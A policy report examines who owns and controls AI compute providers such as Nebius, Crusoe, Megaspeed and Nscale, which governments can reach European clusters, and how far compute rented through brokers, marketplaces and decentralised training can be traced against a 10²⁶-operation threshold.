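The businesses Nebius sold had accounted for more than 95 per cent of the group's revenue and more than 95 per cent of its staff. Nebius kept a data centre in Mäntsälä, Finland, for which the group had signed the agreement in 2015, and a team of engineers, many of whom had worked together for over a decade. It had 1,371 employees in March 2025.

Nebius also kept three smaller businesses: Avride, which develops self-driving vehicles; Toloka, which supplies AI training data; and TripleTen, which teaches technology skills. Its 28 per cent stake in the database company ClickHouse came from a former internal project. Nebius launched a new version of its cloud platform in October 2024 and said it had completely rebuilt the software.

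Nebius told investors that it had no employees, customers, suppliers or business partners in Russia and earned no revenue there. It said it had reviewed its operations, legal affairs, staff and technology to make sure no old connections remained. Yandex's *Annual Report — 2025* (2026) supports the legal separation by naming a Russian company, YANDEX IPJSC, as the parent of today's Yandex group.

No public independent audit appears to confirm or contradict Nebius's wider claim. Its contracts with Microsoft and Meta suggest that two demanding customers were satisfied, but neither has published its checks. The claim also leaves open whether a former colleague in Russia knows about weaknesses in older software or has kept a way into a system. Finding out would require inspecting the code and the accounts with permission to change it.

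Nebius still warned that, because of its history, banks and customers might take longer to complete know-your-customer checks on it. It also said it couldn't guarantee that it had complied with every sanctions and export law, a common warning for an international company. It warned about data-security attacks in general, including state-sponsored ones, and reported no incident that had materially harmed its finances or business relationships.

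The legal risk most directly connected to the sale was a possible tax dispute. Nebius had received some of its own shares as payment, and it warned that the Dutch authorities might demand more tax on them. It also pointed out that no treaty requires Dutch courts to enforce American judgments, which could make it harder for US claimants to recover money.

### Who controls Nebius?

A family trust that Volozh established held about 55 per cent of Nebius's votes in March 2025, although its economic interest was only about 13 per cent. Nebius, like CoreWeave, has Class B shares with ten votes each and Class A shares with one. The share counts at the end of 2024 give the total:

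200 million Class A shares × 1 vote = 200 million votes

35.7 million Class B shares × 10 votes = 357 million votes

Total = 557 million votes

The trust therefore had about 306 million votes, more than all the Class A shares combined. It couldn't necessarily dismiss a director during a term, because that requires two-thirds of the votes cast. But all the directors were serving one-year terms, so the trust could probably refuse to reappoint them.

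That majority may since have disappeared. If the trust kept the same number of shares, Nebius would have to issue only about 56 million new Class A shares to bring it down to half the votes:

306 million ÷ 50% − 557 million = about 56 million

Nebius could sell the 126 million Class A shares it already held in its own name, and its convertible bonds could add new shares. Even with slightly less than half the votes, the trust would probably win most decisions, because many small shareholders don't vote.

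Nvidia has far less voting power than the trust. In December 2024, Nebius sold about 33 million Class A shares, carrying about 6 per cent of the votes, for $700 million. Nvidia bought only some of them, investing alongside the venture capital firm Accel and the investment manager Orbis. Its $2 billion investment in March 2026 made it a more important shareholder, but Class A shares alone couldn't plausibly give it as many votes as the trust.

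### Four checks on ownership

"Who owns this neocloud?" can mean four different things, and each requires different records.

| Check | What it establishes | Where to look | Evidence for Nebius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | Who holds title to the shares or equipment | Company registers, accounts, and public filings of lenders' claims | A Dutch parent and its named subsidiaries |
| Beneficial ownership | Who ultimately benefits | Annual reports, disclosures by large shareholders, and ownership registers | Volozh's family trust, with about 13% in March 2025, and other investors |
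| Voting control | Who can choose the directors | Articles of association, share counts and shareholder agreements | The trust, with about 55% in March 2025 |
| Practical control | Who can direct staff, change software or cut off money | Employment and service contracts, loan agreements and technical audits | Nebius's own review and its public contracts |

Only shareholders can inspect Nebius's register of shareholders, so legal ownership is harder to check than it looks. Nebius also reported that at the end of 2024 its controls couldn't reliably confirm that its equipment existed and belonged to it. It blamed the upheaval of the sale, counted equipment at its main sites and expected to fix the problem by the end of 2025. Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2026) announced a change of auditor in February 2026. Outsiders should be cautious about relying on the company's asset list, although none of this suggests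 that someone else secretly owned the machines.

US securities rules generally require anyone with more than 5 per cent of a listed class of voting shares to disclose the holding. At the end of 2024, 5 per cent of Nebius's Class A shares was about 10 million shares, or 1.8 per cent of all votes. Smaller investors can remain anonymous, though one acting alone would have little influence.

Private companies are harder to check. Britain publishes the names of people with significant control over most companies, which helps with a firm such as Nscale. In March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their beneficial owners, and those reports had not been public. EU countries have restricted public access to their ownership registers since a 2022 court ruling.

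Voting control needs its own check because some sanctions depend on it. The US Treasury automatically extends its sanctions to a company if sanctioned people own at least half of it, but not if they merely control it. EU sanctions can also reach companies that a sanctioned person controls. If the EU sanctioned Volozh again, whether he could direct his trust's votes would matter more than the trust's 13 per cent economic interest.

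Practical control can also come from a contract. Under a March 2026 agreement, Meta must buy up to $15 billion of capacity that Nebius doesn't sell to other customers, according to Nebius (2026). The agreement makes Meta very important to Nebius's income but gives it no votes. A lender or software supplier can have similar influence, which an ownership register wouldn't show.

### Gulf investors in Crusoe

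Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, invested in Crusoe in 2024. Its asset-management arm, Mubadala Capital, co-led a $1.38 billion funding round in October 2025 that valued Crusoe at more than $10 billion. The round's investors together therefore bought less than 14 per cent of the company. Abu Dhabi's government ultimately owns Mubadala, so the beneficial ownership of its stake is fairly clear. Voting control is harder to establish, because an investor in a private company can negotiate a board seat or a veto without disclosing it publicly.

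The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, can review a deal that gives a foreign investor control of a US business. It can also review some smaller investments that come with a board seat, access to private technical information or a say in important decisions. This second power covers only businesses that deal with critical technology, certain infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

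A neocloud might fall outside those categories. A company that buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out doesn't necessarily develop critical technology, and the rules list only certain kinds of infrastructure. Even if a neocloud did fall within them, a passive stake with no special rights wouldn't usually be reviewed. CFIUS also keeps its reviews confidential, so it may have examined Mubadala's investment in Crusoe even though no decision is public.

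### Megaspeed's suspected Chinese links

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, separated from a Chinese video-game business in 2023 and bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia replied that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that Nvidia's own enquiries had found no sign of diverted chips.

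Nvidia's reply covers legal ownership and the location of the chips, but not who funded Megaspeed, who directed its managers or who used its machines. An investigator would need bank records, loan agreements and customer contracts to find out. A Singapore company register could not clear Megaspeed, though being under investigation is not proof of wrongdoing.

Export rules the Commerce Department issued in October 2023 require a licence to send advanced chips to China and many other countries, including the United Arab Emirates. They also require one for sales to a buyer anywhere else if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Selling to a Singapore company with a Chinese parent would need a licence, but selling to a company that had formally cut ties with its Chinese parent might not. The ban on knowingly selling chips for an illegal export would still apply.

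The table shows how these rules apply to typical cases. It leaves out special circumstances, such as a site near a military base or a buyer on a US blacklist.

| Event | CFIUS review | Export licence |
|---|---|---|
| A Gulf fund takes control of a US neocloud | Possible | Not needed while the chips stay in the US |
| A Gulf fund buys a small passive stake | Usually not | Not needed while the chips stay in the US |
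| A US neocloud sends advanced chips to Abu Dhabi | No, because nobody is buying a US business | Needed |
| A Singapore company with a Chinese parent buys chips | No | Needed |
| A Singapore company without one buys chips for Malaysia | No | Usually not |
| Nebius builds a new data centre in New Jersey | Usually not | Not needed |

Nebius can therefore expand in the United States without either kind of approval, even though a foreign trust or its founder may control it. CFIUS reviews purchases of existing businesses, so it generally doesn't cover a foreign company that builds a new one. It could review the deal if Nebius bought an American neocloud.

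Foreign lenders can also stay outside both systems. CFIUS doesn't normally treat an ordinary loan as an investment, but it may review the loan when a default is about to give the lender control. A foreign lender could therefore influence a neocloud's spending for years before CFIUS reviewed its loan.

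## Who controls the European neoclouds that host frontier labs?

No single country controls these clusters. The host country controls the land and the power supply, but the chips and the largest tenants are American. Nscale, a London neocloud that spun out of a crypto-mining business in early 2024, is the best-documented case. It describes several of its sites as "sovereign", although its most important customers are Microsoft and Anthropic.

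### Four meanings of "sovereign" compute

"Sovereign compute" can mean compute that is located in a country, owned there, subject only to that country's law, or reserved for that country's users. Announcements rarely specify which meaning applies.

In July 2025, Nscale (2025) announced a 230 MW campus at Narvik, in northern Norway, with OpenAI and Aker, a Norwegian investment company. The campus is intended for "sovereign AI workloads across Europe". It meets the location test but fails the other three.

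| Meaning of "sovereign" | Does Narvik qualify? |
|---|---|
| Located in Norway | Yes |
| Owned in Norway | No. Nscale is British, and Aker owns about a quarter of it |
| Subject to Norwegian law alone | No. US law reaches the tenant and the chips, and British law reaches Nscale |
| Reserved for Norwegian users | No. Microsoft is the main tenant |

Narvik was once mostly Norwegian. Aker owned half of the joint venture behind it, plus 9.3 per cent of Nscale, which owned the other half:

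50% + (9.3% × 50%) = about 55%

In March 2026 Aker exchanged its half of the Narvik project for more Nscale shares and invested $350 million in cash. Aker (2026) put its resulting stake in Nscale at 23.9 per cent, counting shares that Nscale may still have to issue. Aker's interest in the project therefore fell by more than half.

The original announcement, as republished by FinancialReports, promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access and offered surplus capacity to users elsewhere in northern Europe. It did not specify how many GPUs the Norwegian users would get.

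### Who owns Nscale?

Aker is Nscale's largest known shareholder. The others with at least 5 per cent are Sandton Capital Partners, an investment firm; Nvidia, which holds its stake through warrants; and a trust linked to Nscale's founder and chief executive, Josh Payne, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia-Backed Cloud Platform Nscale Files For IPO*. Dell, Nokia, Citadel and Jane Street also invested in the March 2026 funding round, which valued Nscale at $14.6 billion, Datacenter Forum reports.

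Aker may be able to veto some major decisions at Nscale. It expected to hold 25.8 per cent of Nscale's existing shares after Nscale bought a US power company. Under British company law, anyone with more than 25 per cent of the votes can block a change to a company's constitution. If each Nscale share carries one vote, Aker would be just above that level, but a stock-market listing would probably take it below.

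Nscale planned to list in New York in 2026 but postponed to 2027. Its managers had hoped for a valuation above $30 billion, while investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion, according to 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026). If Nscale sold $3 billion of new shares at a valuation of $17.5 billion, Aker's stake would fall to about 22 per cent.

Nscale needs outside financing. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's debt rose from $137 million at the end of June 2026 to $5.5 billion three months later. Nscale lost $1.69 billion on revenue of $307.5 million in the first nine months of the year. In September it agreed more than $3 billion in convertible financing, of which Nvidia committed $2 billion. If Nvidia converted that $2 billion into shares at a valuation of about $17.5 billion, it would gain roughly another 10 per cent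 of the company.

### What is running and what is only planned

Nscale had about 50,000 GPUs running at seven sites in November 2026, about 11 per cent of the roughly 461,000 it had installed or promised to customers, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей*. At the end of August it had 25,000 GPUs on 55 MW, or 2.2 kW each. At that ratio, 50,000 GPUs would need about 110 MW, less than half of what Nscale plans for Narvik alone.

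The original target for Narvik was 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, twice as many as Nscale was running across all its sites in November. OpenAI was expected to take about half the capacity but never signed a contract. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 Vera Rubin chips there, in addition to an earlier commitment of $6.2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

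OpenAI may still use Narvik through Microsoft. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* says it will, while Mobile Europe's *OpenAI pulls out of Norway deal with Microsoft as substitute* says only that it might. Nscale's contract is with Microsoft, so Nscale's customer list might not include OpenAI even if OpenAI uses the site.

Nscale's British plans have shrunk the most. In September 2025 Nscale (2025) promised up to 58,640 GPUs in the UK:

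- 23,040 for Microsoft at Loughton, in Essex
- up to 31,000 for OpenAI, under the name Stargate UK
- 4,600 in partnership with Nvidia's cloud service

OpenAI paused its part in April 2026, and Microsoft withdrew from Loughton in October. Together they accounted for 92 per cent of the promised GPUs. Google may be taking some of the capacity, since The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* reports that the company is taking an Nscale data centre in London.

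Microsoft pulled out of the Loughton project because the site might not get grid power until the early 2030s, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*. Ministers had promoted the site as Britain's largest sovereign AI data centre, but in March 2026 it was still a scaffolding yard, according to Mint's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale’s UK AI data centre project*. Nscale says it remains committed to the project and is looking for other sources of power.

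The table compares Nscale's sites with three other European projects. US export rules also apply to Nvidia chips at any of them.

| Site | Owner | Operator | Tenant | Power | Status in late 2026 | Local law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glomfjord, Norway | Nscale | Nscale | Not disclosed | 30 MW; 60 MW planned | Operating | Norwegian |
| Narvik, Norway | Nscale | Nscale | Microsoft | 230 MW planned | Under construction; running capacity not disclosed | Norwegian |
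| Sines, Portugal | Start Campus (building) | Nscale | Microsoft | About 20 MW at first | Under construction in March; opening not confirmed | Portuguese and EU |
| Loughton, England | Nscale | Nscale | None announced | 50 MW planned | Waiting for power | British |
| Mäntsälä, Finland | Nebius | Nebius | Various cloud customers | 75 MW planned | Operating | Finnish and EU |
| Fluidstack's French project | Not disclosed | Fluidstack | Not disclosed | 1 GW planned | Announced; construction not confirmed | French and EU |
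| Essonne, France | Mistral (chips) | Mistral | Mistral and its customers | 40 MW planned | Announced; running capacity not confirmed | French and EU |

Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* gives the power figures for Glomfjord and Sines.

Nebius's Finnish data centre is closer to European control than Narvik, because the site is in the EU and the parent company is Dutch. Nebius expects to open more capacity in Finland in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Nebius Group Maps Out Financing for $45 Billion AI Buildout*. But its large contract with Microsoft is for a site in New Jersey, so we can infer little from the Finnish site about European influence over American labs.

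Fluidstack signed a memorandum with the French government in February 2025 for a 1 GW site, with a first phase costing €10 billion. The memorandum doesn't oblige anyone to build the site. Fluidstack's large sites with published leases are in the United States.

Mistral, the French AI developer, comes closest to fitting all four meanings of "sovereign". In June 2025 it announced its own computing service, which would start with 18,000 Nvidia chips in Essonne, south of Paris. The developer, operator and site would all be French. But Mistral needs American chips, has American shareholders and rents from CoreWeave.

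ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is the AI developer with the best-documented use of Nscale's European machines. It already uses Nscale's data centres in Norway and Iceland and was Nscale's largest source of revenue in 2025, according to the Financial Times, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*. ByteDance's payments were small, since Nscale's total revenue that year was only $33 million.

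### Which state can reach the cluster?

Suppose an American lab trains a model on Nvidia chips at a Norwegian site that Nscale runs. Norway, Britain, the United States and the EU would each have power over a different part of the arrangement.

Norway has required data-centre operators to register with its communications authority since 2025. It can also refuse a site permits, restrict its power supply or obtain a court order to seize its servers. But if the lab has encrypted its drives and keeps the keys in California, Norwegian police could seize the servers without being able to read the model.

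Norway's competition authority has already had a chance to review the ownership of the Narvik project. It published a merger notice for the joint venture between Aker and Nscale (Konkurransetilsynet, 2025). In a merger review, the authority assesses whether a deal would harm competition, so it wouldn't normally consider which models tenants train.

Britain could impose sanctions that forbid Nscale to serve a particular customer, and it can review investments in the company on national-security grounds when a shareholder's stake passes 25 per cent. Aker's stake in Nscale's existing shares passed that level in March 2026. Britain usually keeps these reviews confidential unless it imposes conditions, so it may have reviewed the deal without announcing it.

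The United States can act on both the lab and the chips. An American lab must obey US court orders about its models wherever it stores them. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets American authorities demand data controlled by a cloud provider under US jurisdiction, even if the data are stored abroad. In June 2025 a senior legal executive at Microsoft France told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach US authorities without French consent. Microsoft could also face such a demand if it rented the Norwegian cluster and provided it to the lab.

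The United States is gaining leverage over Nscale, which is building data centres in Texas and West Virginia and plans to list its shares in New York. American courts could more easily enforce an order against a company with billions of dollars of assets in the country than against one that operated only in Europe.

The EU has the least power over the training run. Norway is in the European Economic Area but not the EU, so it doesn't automatically adopt new EU laws. The EU's AI Act applies when the lab offers the finished model in the EU, wherever it was trained. The EU could therefore keep the model off its market, but it couldn't order the Norwegian site to stop training it.

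If Norway cut the power, the lab would probably lose time but keep its model. Labs regularly save checkpoints, copies of a model's state from which they can resume training. A checkpoint can be about seven times as large as the model's weights, but the lab could copy even a trillion-parameter model's checkpoint in minutes over a fast connection.

The lab could then continue at another site if it had enough free GPUs there, which might be difficult during a shortage. If the US government ordered the lab to stop, the order would apply wherever the lab trained.

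### Do these sites give European governments leverage?

Host governments arguably have leverage because few sites already have power. Before approving a site or its grid connection, a government can set conditions, such as a guaranteed share of the machines for local researchers or a right to inspect the cluster. A lab that has moved much of its work to the site would lose heavily if it refused later demands. In Norway's case, a domestic company, Aker, is also one of Nscale's main shareholders.

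European policy seems to affect where labs go. OpenAI cited high electricity prices and uncertainty over training data rules when it paused Stargate UK, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Takes Over Norway Stargate Site as OpenAI Reworks Europe Strategy*. But because OpenAI responded by leaving, Britain gained no influence over its models. The threat of losing a project can make a government less willing to impose conditions.

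Sceptics say Europe supplies land and electricity while American companies make the important decisions. Nscale's recent history mostly supports this view. OpenAI withdrew from Narvik without having signed anything, and Microsoft's decision left Loughton without an announced customer. Nvidia supplies Nscale's chips and much of its new capital, but has not promised Nscale priority when chips are scarce.

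Nscale's largest contract with a frontier lab is for capacity at its Monarch campus in West Virginia, not in Europe. Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $44.6 billion for that capacity, about 42 per cent of the value of all Nscale's signed contracts. Nscale plans to deliver up to 2 GW there by mid-2028, nearly nine times the initial capacity planned for Narvik. Norway could close Narvik without affecting most of what Nscale has promised to Anthropic.

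European governments would have more leverage if a lab came to depend on one of their sites. That seems unlikely while the sites are so small. Even with its first 230 MW complete, Nscale's Narvik campus would have less than a seventh of the power that CoreWeave had active in September 2026.

ByteDance's use of the Norwegian and Icelandic sites may soon show how far American control extends. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules requiring licences for some data centres abroad that provide significant computing capacity to Chinese companies. Hindustan Times says that operators already serving such customers have 90 days after the rules take effect to obtain a licence. The Straits Times' *Singapore-based DayOne is said to pause US IPO plans* mentions new restrictions only for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, so it is unclear whether the licence requirement applies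 in Norway. If it does, and ByteDance's share of the capacity counts as significant, Nscale, a British company, would need a US licence to keep serving ByteDance from Norway.

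## Can compute be traced through brokers and peer marketplaces?

Compute rented through brokers and peer marketplaces can be traced only partly. The middleman usually knows who the customer is, while the operator knows where the machine is and how heavily it is used, so there may be no one who holds the complete record. This gap in the records matters little for frontier training, because the largest runs need far more chips than small sellers can offer. It matters more for smaller training runs, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and everyday use of models.

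### Following one rental

SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* divides the market into traditional hyperscalers, neocloud giants, emerging neoclouds, and a fourth group of brokers, platforms and aggregators. A broker typically takes a block of GPUs from an operator and resells it in smaller pieces or for shorter periods. An exchange lets a tenant sell the unused months of its contract. A marketplace lists machines that belong to many hosts.

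Vast.ai is a marketplace whose hosts range from individuals with one gaming PC to professional data centres. It invites neoclouds to list unused capacity, and hosts keep 75 per cent of the revenue, according to its page *For Neoclouds*. A single GPU can therefore involve a landlord, a neocloud, a marketplace and a renter, and the renter may have customers of its own.

The table follows one rental through each kind of seller. The rows for brokers and exchanges describe typical arrangements, and individual contracts may differ.

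| Seller | Who knows the buyer | Who knows the exact location | Who can observe the workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent neocloud | The neocloud | The neocloud and its landlord | The neocloud, in outline |
| Broker | The broker, and sometimes the operator | The operator | The operator, in outline |
| Exchange for unused contracts | The exchange, and sometimes the original tenant | The operator | The operator, in outline |
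| Nvidia's matching service | The provider, once it accepts the request | The provider; the buyer first sees only the region | The provider, in outline |
| Vast.ai | Vast.ai, through the account and payment | The host; the renter sees the country | The host, for its own machines |

Nvidia's matching service initially hides customers and providers from each other so that providers compete on technical merit. Under Nvidia's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions*, a customer sees the specifications, region and available capacity but not the provider's name. The provider learns the customer's name only when it formally accepts the request. The two sides know each other's identity before they sign, and they must then tell Nvidia how much capacity they contracted, when the contract starts and how long it lasts. But Nvidia says it will not generally know who was matched with whom, so its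 records are better evidence of how much capacity was contracted than of who is using it.

On Vast.ai, the renter may never learn who owns the machine. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Vast.ai* that they rented a GPU in Czechia and could only guess the host from its IP address, which pointed to two possible companies. Renters can track a data centre by its ID number, but the ID doesn't reveal the company's name.

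*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that a provider could probably use billing records and basic data on hardware use to distinguish large-scale training from running a finished model, and to measure how much compute the job consumed. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider couldn't establish what data the customer trained on or whether the customer had tested the model for dangerous abilities. The argument works best when one provider hosts the whole job, because each host can measure only the part that runs on its own machines.

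### Many sellers with few chips

SemiAnalysis tracked 124 GPU cloud providers in October 2024, 169 in March 2025 and 209 in November 2025. The list includes hyperscalers, marketplaces and government-backed projects, so it isn't a count of neoclouds alone. Attwood (2025) also includes Vast.ai among the 14 case studies in *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers*, but says it is technically a marketplace.

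The number of companies is a poor guide to where the chips are. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) rated 84 of the 209 providers and put their share of the market at 95 per cent by volume. The other 125 companies, more than half of the total, would then share about 5 per cent.

Most of those 125 companies are small, even on a generous estimate. If all of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 had been available to rent, 5 per cent would be 1 million, or an average of 8,000 per company. The real average must be lower, because Meta, Google and others use many of their chips themselves. Some of the 125 will be much larger than average, and others may have only a few servers.

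Vast.ai had more than 17,000 GPUs and 123,000 users, according to its competitor GPU Mart, which has no access to Vast.ai's records but no obvious reason to exaggerate its size. If the GPU count is right, Vast.ai had less than 0.1 per cent of the world's AI compute, even if all its GPUs were H100s. Many are not, since it also accepts gaming cards such as the RTX 4090.

### How many GPUs does a 10²⁶ run need?

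US rules on frontier AI have often used 10²⁶ operations as the size at which a training run deserves special attention. An H100 can perform roughly 989 trillion operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. In practice it might achieve 40 per cent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Over 90 days, one H100 would complete:

989 × 10¹² × 40% × 7,776,000 seconds = 3.08 × 10²¹ operations

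10²⁶ ÷ (3.08 × 10²¹) = about 32,500 H100s

This comes to 70 million GPU-hours. At the $1.50 to $2.10 an hour implied by CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the rent would be between $105 million and $147 million, so a broker could hardly overlook the customer.

The run needs fewer GPUs if it lasts longer or uses faster chips. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* puts a Blackwell package, one generation after the H100, at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

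| Chip | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32,500 | 16,300 |
| Blackwell | 12,900 | 6,400 |

Training at lower precision could roughly halve these numbers again. A rule that counted GPUs would therefore soon be out of date. Counting operations per second instead would keep the rule independent of the chip generation.

Marketplaces are far below this scale. Vast.ai's 17,000 GPUs would need about 172 days to finish the run if they were all H100s on one fast network, but they are not all H100s and do not share such a network. Vast.ai offers clusters on request, though Nanos and colleagues had not been able to try one. Its ordinary product is a container, a packaged software environment on somebody else's machine.

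Mid-sized neoclouds come much closer to being able to host a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Nscale's seven sites averaged about 7,000 GPUs in November 2026. A site of that size would need more than a year to complete such a run with H100s, but only about five months with Blackwell chips. The 30,000 Vera Rubin chips that Microsoft agreed to rent at Narvik would be more than enough on their own. An independent neocloud can therefore host a run of this size, but it needs one of its largest sites and probably a customer whose identity it knows.

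### Why splitting a job among sellers is hard

In conventional training, every GPU works on a share of the data and then exchanges its results with all the others before the next step. Inside a cluster, this exchange takes a fraction of a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that it would take about eight days for a model with 671 billion parameters over home internet connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last about 5,000 years.

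Developers can reduce this traffic by letting each site train alone for many steps and share only the accumulated changes. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind researchers, sites trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality. Developers can also compress what they send. But the loss of quality grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has roughly the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result.

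Failures and mixed hardware cause further trouble, because one broken or slow machine delays the rest if all must finish a step together. A newer version of the method lets separate groups of chips continue when one group fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that, in simulations with frequent failures, this kept 88 per cent of the system's work useful, compared with 27 per cent for conventional training. Google also combined two generations of its own chips in one run without losing quality. But Google controlled all the machines, while a buyer who rents from strangers must also check whether each one did the work it was paid for.

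### Training over distant machines in 2025 and 2026

The table compares the main results, with INTELLECT-1 from 2024 as a starting point. "Time computing" is the share of each round that the machines spent training instead of exchanging results. This share isn't comparable with the 40 per cent in the 10²⁶ calculation, which is how much of a chip's top speed a run achieves.

| Run | Parameters | Machines | Time computing |
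|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 nodes with 112 H100s | About 82% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | Not stated | Not stated |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025), reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | More than 800 nodes | Not stated |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups of at least eight B200s | About 94.5% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | Four US regions | Not stated for this run |

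Covenant-72B is the most relevant to tracing, because anyone with suitable hardware could join its training run. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes rounds of 20 minutes of training followed by about 70 seconds of communication, over links no faster than 500 megabits per second. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, though it did worse on some other tests. So the method works at that size, but the model was far from the frontier of 2026.

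At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues can't give an exact number because they counted blockchain IDs, which can change owner. The project checked whether each contribution improved the model, which doesn't require knowing who sent it. The run wasn't fully decentralised, though, because participants exchanged their updates through accounts at Cloudflare, an internet company that might have records useful for tracing them.

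Google's run across four regions raises fewer problems for a regulator. It used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centres can often get without building a new network. The technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), estimates that to keep their chips busy 90 per cent of the time, two data centres training a 5-billion-parameter model would need 183 gigabits per second with conventional methods and 0.75 with the new method and compression. A company could therefore train one model at several rented sites, but it would sign all the contracts itself.

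*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large firm that links its own sites from a community that trains over the internet with no central control. It warns that both could make training harder to detect and shut down. Linking sites is already common, since several frontier models have been trained across more than one data centre. Community training is harder to trace but much smaller in scale.

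Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier training, so at those rates they could catch up in five or six years. Epoch AI doubts that they will do so this decade, because the organisers would have to attract a huge amount of hardware. The largest active network it found, which trained Covenant-72B, ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take three and a half years.

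There are precedents for larger networks. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy enough AI hardware to easily pass 10²⁶ operations. But Bitcoin pays its participants automatically for work that is trivial to verify, and nobody has yet built a comparable way to pay for AI training on that scale.

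Expert opinion has moved a little since early 2025. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil called frontier training on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible and thought training across several small data centres was more plausible. The later results support his view of small data centres. For networks of ordinary computers, Epoch AI now considers the technical obstacles surmountable and the supply of chips the main limit.

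### What sellers check

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks at marketplaces seem to focus on the people offering machines. Vast.ai requires hosts to verify their identity and sign a hosting agreement, according to its page *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*. *Become a Certified Data Center* lists the requirements for Vast.ai's "certified" label: at least five servers, a registered business that owns the equipment, and owners who pass an identity check. Vast.ai also encourages these sellers to get security certificates. These checks protect renters from fraudulent hosts but don't establish who the renters are.

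Payments are the best-documented way to trace renters. Vast.ai accepts cards through Stripe and cryptocurrency through Coinbase and Crypto.com. These companies generally have to identify their own customers, so an investigator could often find the payer, though the payer may not be the person using the GPU.

Nvidia's matching service requires users to give a business email address and their organisation's name, and to confirm that they can sign contracts on its behalf. Nvidia accepts no responsibility for whether users obey the law, which leaves any closer check to the provider that signs the contract.

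A high rating in independent tests is no evidence that a provider verifies its customers well. The detailed criteria that Nanos and colleagues sent to providers in August 2025 cover security audits, network separation, software updates and much else, but include no question about know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Only 37 of the 84 providers they rated earned a recommendation, and some of the rest lacked even a basic security certificate.

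### What a large-cluster rule would catch

Suppose a rule applied to any cluster that could complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The table shows how many H100s would finish each of several jobs in 90 days. For Marin and Covenant-72B, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens.

| Job | Operations | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
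| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 163,000 |
| The threshold | 10²⁶ | 32,500 |
| Training GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,500 |
| Training Marin's 535-billion-parameter model | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| Training Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 150 |
| Fine-tuning Covenant-72B | 6.4 × 10²¹ | 2 |

The rule would cover training runs like that of xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run according to Epoch AI, although developers may not have published the size of newer runs. If the duty fell on the operator, the rule would work even when a broker had resold the capacity, because resale doesn't change a cluster's size. It would also cover large clusters that only run finished models. A company training at several sites could fall outside the rule unless it counted linked sites together. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a run across a dozen sites but expects developers to build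 multi-gigawatt data centres first, and each of those would exceed the threshold alone.

Marin, an open research project, would fall far below the line. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the run as the largest ever conducted openly and live, with the main training scheduled to finish on 1 December 2026. A foundation set up by Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife donated the compute, so even here the provider of the capacity wasn't its user. The public could follow this run online, but a private developer could rent the same capacity from a modest neocloud and publish nothing.

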